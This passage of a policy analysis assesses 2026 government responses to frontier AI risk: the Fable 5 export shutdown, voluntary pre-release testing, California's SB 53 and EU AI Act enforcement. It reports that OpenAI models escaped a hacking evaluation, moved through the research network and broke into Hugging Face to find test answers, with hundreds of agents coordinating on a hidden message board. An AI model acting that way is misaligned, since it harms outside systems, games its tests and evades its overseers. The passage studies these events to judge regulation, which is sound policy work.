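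But officials could also have asked Anthropic to block the technique while keeping the model running. If this milder option had removed 70% of the danger at a cost of $300 million, its net benefit would have been $3.2 billion in the first case and $400 million in the second, making it the better choice in both.

Whether the milder option was available depends on what was said in the disputed phone calls. The government needed a stronger measure if Anthropic refused to fix the problem, as officials suggest. But if the company was willing to fix it, the shutdown caused major disruption for little extra safety.

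Some of that harm fell on people who protect computer systems. Mythos 5 was available only to defenders chosen by Anthropic, and all of them lost access for two weeks. Fable 5 was available to a much wider public. Anthropic described the order as recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If weaker models can produce the same results without a bypass, blocking those results in Fable 5 protects very few people.

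Anthropic's wider promises could do more good. It offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses of those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of bypasses.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would consider:

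- how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that bypass would score low on the first measure. With such a scale, officials might have chosen a milder response in June.

It is unclear how many of these changes the order caused. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and already expected to keep updating its classifiers. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government.

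Any attacks that the order prevented are even harder to count. Someone who planned to misuse Fable 5 in June would have left no trace after the shutdown, or might have used another model instead. The absence of a known disaster during those weeks is almost no evidence that the order prevented one, because a disaster was unlikely with or without it.

### Whether it slowed the wrong company

The order might have made AI more dangerous by punishing a comparatively careful developer. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and it says outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, although Anthropic says the model could find the same flaws without any bypass.

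Froman adds that foreign customers now know Washington can cut them off without warning. Some may switch to freely available models, mostly from China, which are less capable and, he thinks, carry extra risks. If many did, the order would have moved them to models over which the American government has even less control.

But the order probably had little effect on the race between developers. It restricted two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Foreign employees' loss of access may have disrupted some work, but the suspension lasted less than three weeks, which is short compared with a lead of several months.

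OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and gave access to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

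Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already used 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to attack its own model and find weaknesses. It planned two more weeks of human testing during the restricted launch. The White House then cleared the model, and OpenAI set the wide release for 9 July, as Holmberg reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

OpenAI accepted a delay of about two weeks without a formal order, just after its rival Anthropic had received one. This is better evidence of changed conduct than anything in the Anthropic case. The order against Anthropic probably made refusal look riskier, but OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month and might have agreed anyway.

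The review did not cover a more serious problem inside OpenAI. At about the same time, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new series, and a more capable unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that downloaded software, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

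Limiting GPT-5.6 to 20 customers could not have prevented the escape, because the models escaped from OpenAI's own test, not from a customer's account. To prevent such incidents, a government would have had to examine how OpenAI ran its tests, as well as what the public version could do.

### Voluntary tests before release

The executive order of 2 June was the government's official plan for reviewing new models. It imposes no new mandatory rules and is milder than a draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

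Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The NSA runs secret benchmarks to test the models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Agencies had until 1 August to design the details (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The Fable 5 shutdown and the GPT-5.6 launch both happened before that deadline.

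The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that would be "government overreach", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

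When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools" to limit a model's spread. The tests are formally voluntary, but a company that refuses them risks an export control letter.

The GPT-5.6 launch suggests that the threat can make companies cooperate. But they get none of the protections of a proper licensing law, such as published criteria, a deadline for officials or a right of appeal. The American AI Security Act would make the reviews compulsory and give officials a deadline.

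CAISI does much of the testing. Under voluntary agreements with major developers, it checks models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. This work began under President Biden (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It has continued under a president who reversed much of Biden's AI policy, which is a good sign for anyone who wants governments to build lasting expertise.

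Testing also has limits. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon reported a new bypass within days. The testers were looking mainly for a universal bypass, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and nobody had found one by the end of June, so Amazon's report doesn't show that they did badly. But officials had no agreed way to decide what to do about a narrow bypass.

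CAISI was probably most useful after the shutdown, because without its own testers the government would have had to rely on either Amazon's or Anthropic's claims about the safeguards. This supports the case for building expertise first, since officials who could have judged the bypass on 12 June might not have needed a worldwide shutdown.

Government tests led Anthropic to promise more access and OpenAI to accept a slower launch, but neither is evidence that the tests reduced harm. To show that, researchers would need to know which dangerous abilities the testers found, whether the developer fixed them because of the tests, and whether attackers could have used another model instead.

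### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes close to requiring reports of every unauthorised intrusion by a model, but it has an important gap.

Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, every three months, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue, and National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

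The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Companies choose their own precautions and disclose how well they work, and the state checks their claims. This approach should suit officials who know less than the companies. The law has already influenced similar laws in New York and Illinois.

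But the state did not get the evidence when it needed it. Mission Local (2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a secret message board that other agents had set up, and that some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In August a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 excludes incidents during safety evaluations, and OpenAI had been running one.

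OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Anthropic and Meta then revealed similar incidents, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of these triggered SB 53 either. A company can therefore comply with the law's reporting duty while its models break into other companies' systems.

The law also does not require outside audits. OpenAI invited independent researchers to investigate but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. The public learned a good deal about the agents but much less about the company's mistakes.

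There has been little visible enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 makes such commitments legally binding. The attorney general later opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reported no penalty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear" whether any company was complying.

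The public will not learn much about incidents soon. The state's first annual report on them is not due until January 2027, and ZwillGen explains that it will contain anonymous totals. If most serious incidents happen during evaluations, those totals could be close to zero even in a year when models repeatedly escaped.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he feared that rules for only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. Auditors might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was weak, but only if they had examined it before the escape. Wiener also has an interest in showing that his first bill was better.

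SB 53 may have the perverse effect of encouraging companies to promise less, because it makes them keep the promises they make. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED. Competition could explain this just as well, and there is no direct evidence that SB 53 caused it. But a law that mainly enforces companies' own promises cannot stop them from lowering their standards.

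SB 53 has at least given California a law it can amend. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This is mostly evidence that the attack, rather than SB 53, changed OpenAI's position. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed better incident reporting among the improvements California needed.

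Since contributing to the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had proposed voluntary certification for developers, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. California can evidently recruit some experts, but it competes for them with the companies it has to oversee.

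SB 53 probably passes the outcome test narrowly. It places little burden on the largest developers, and its main gap became obvious within a year. It would fail the test if officials treated a lack of reports as evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers than California. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million.

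Under the EU's AI Act, all providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Some concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The duties had begun to apply a year earlier, which suggests that many companies waited for the threat of enforcement.

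If these companies now publish their summaries, the law will have changed their conduct without making a catastrophe less likely, because a company can describe its training data perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The questions about security and testing are more relevant to safety, but only if the AI Office can recognize when an answer is persuasive but not good. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing of models.

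A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign, and X signed only the part on safety and security. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still broke into outside systems in 2026. One of these break-ins, the Hugging Face attack, came before the Commission could fine anyone, so it doesn't show that enforcement failed, but it does show that signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company will prevent such attacks.

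The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel for people who work with or for AI companies. Their reports could reveal dangers during training and testing that customers never see. Members of the public can't use the general complaints form to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, but companies that build products on someone else's model can report them through a separate channel.

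Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. An order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine and is more likely to reduce danger directly. The AI Office could issue one against a model with weak safeguards without having to put the right price on the risk.

Campaigners want the Commission to use its powers early, because they expect the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. But the Commission has political reasons to hold back. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. If he retaliated over an AI fine, some of the harm would fall on Europeans, and the outcome test has to include that harm.

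Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, described the August requests as the end of a very cooperative period of supervision in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* on 2 December. Mätzler also reported that providers of models with systemic risk had received additional questions about their safety duties. The AI Office can test a model itself if the answers are inadequate.
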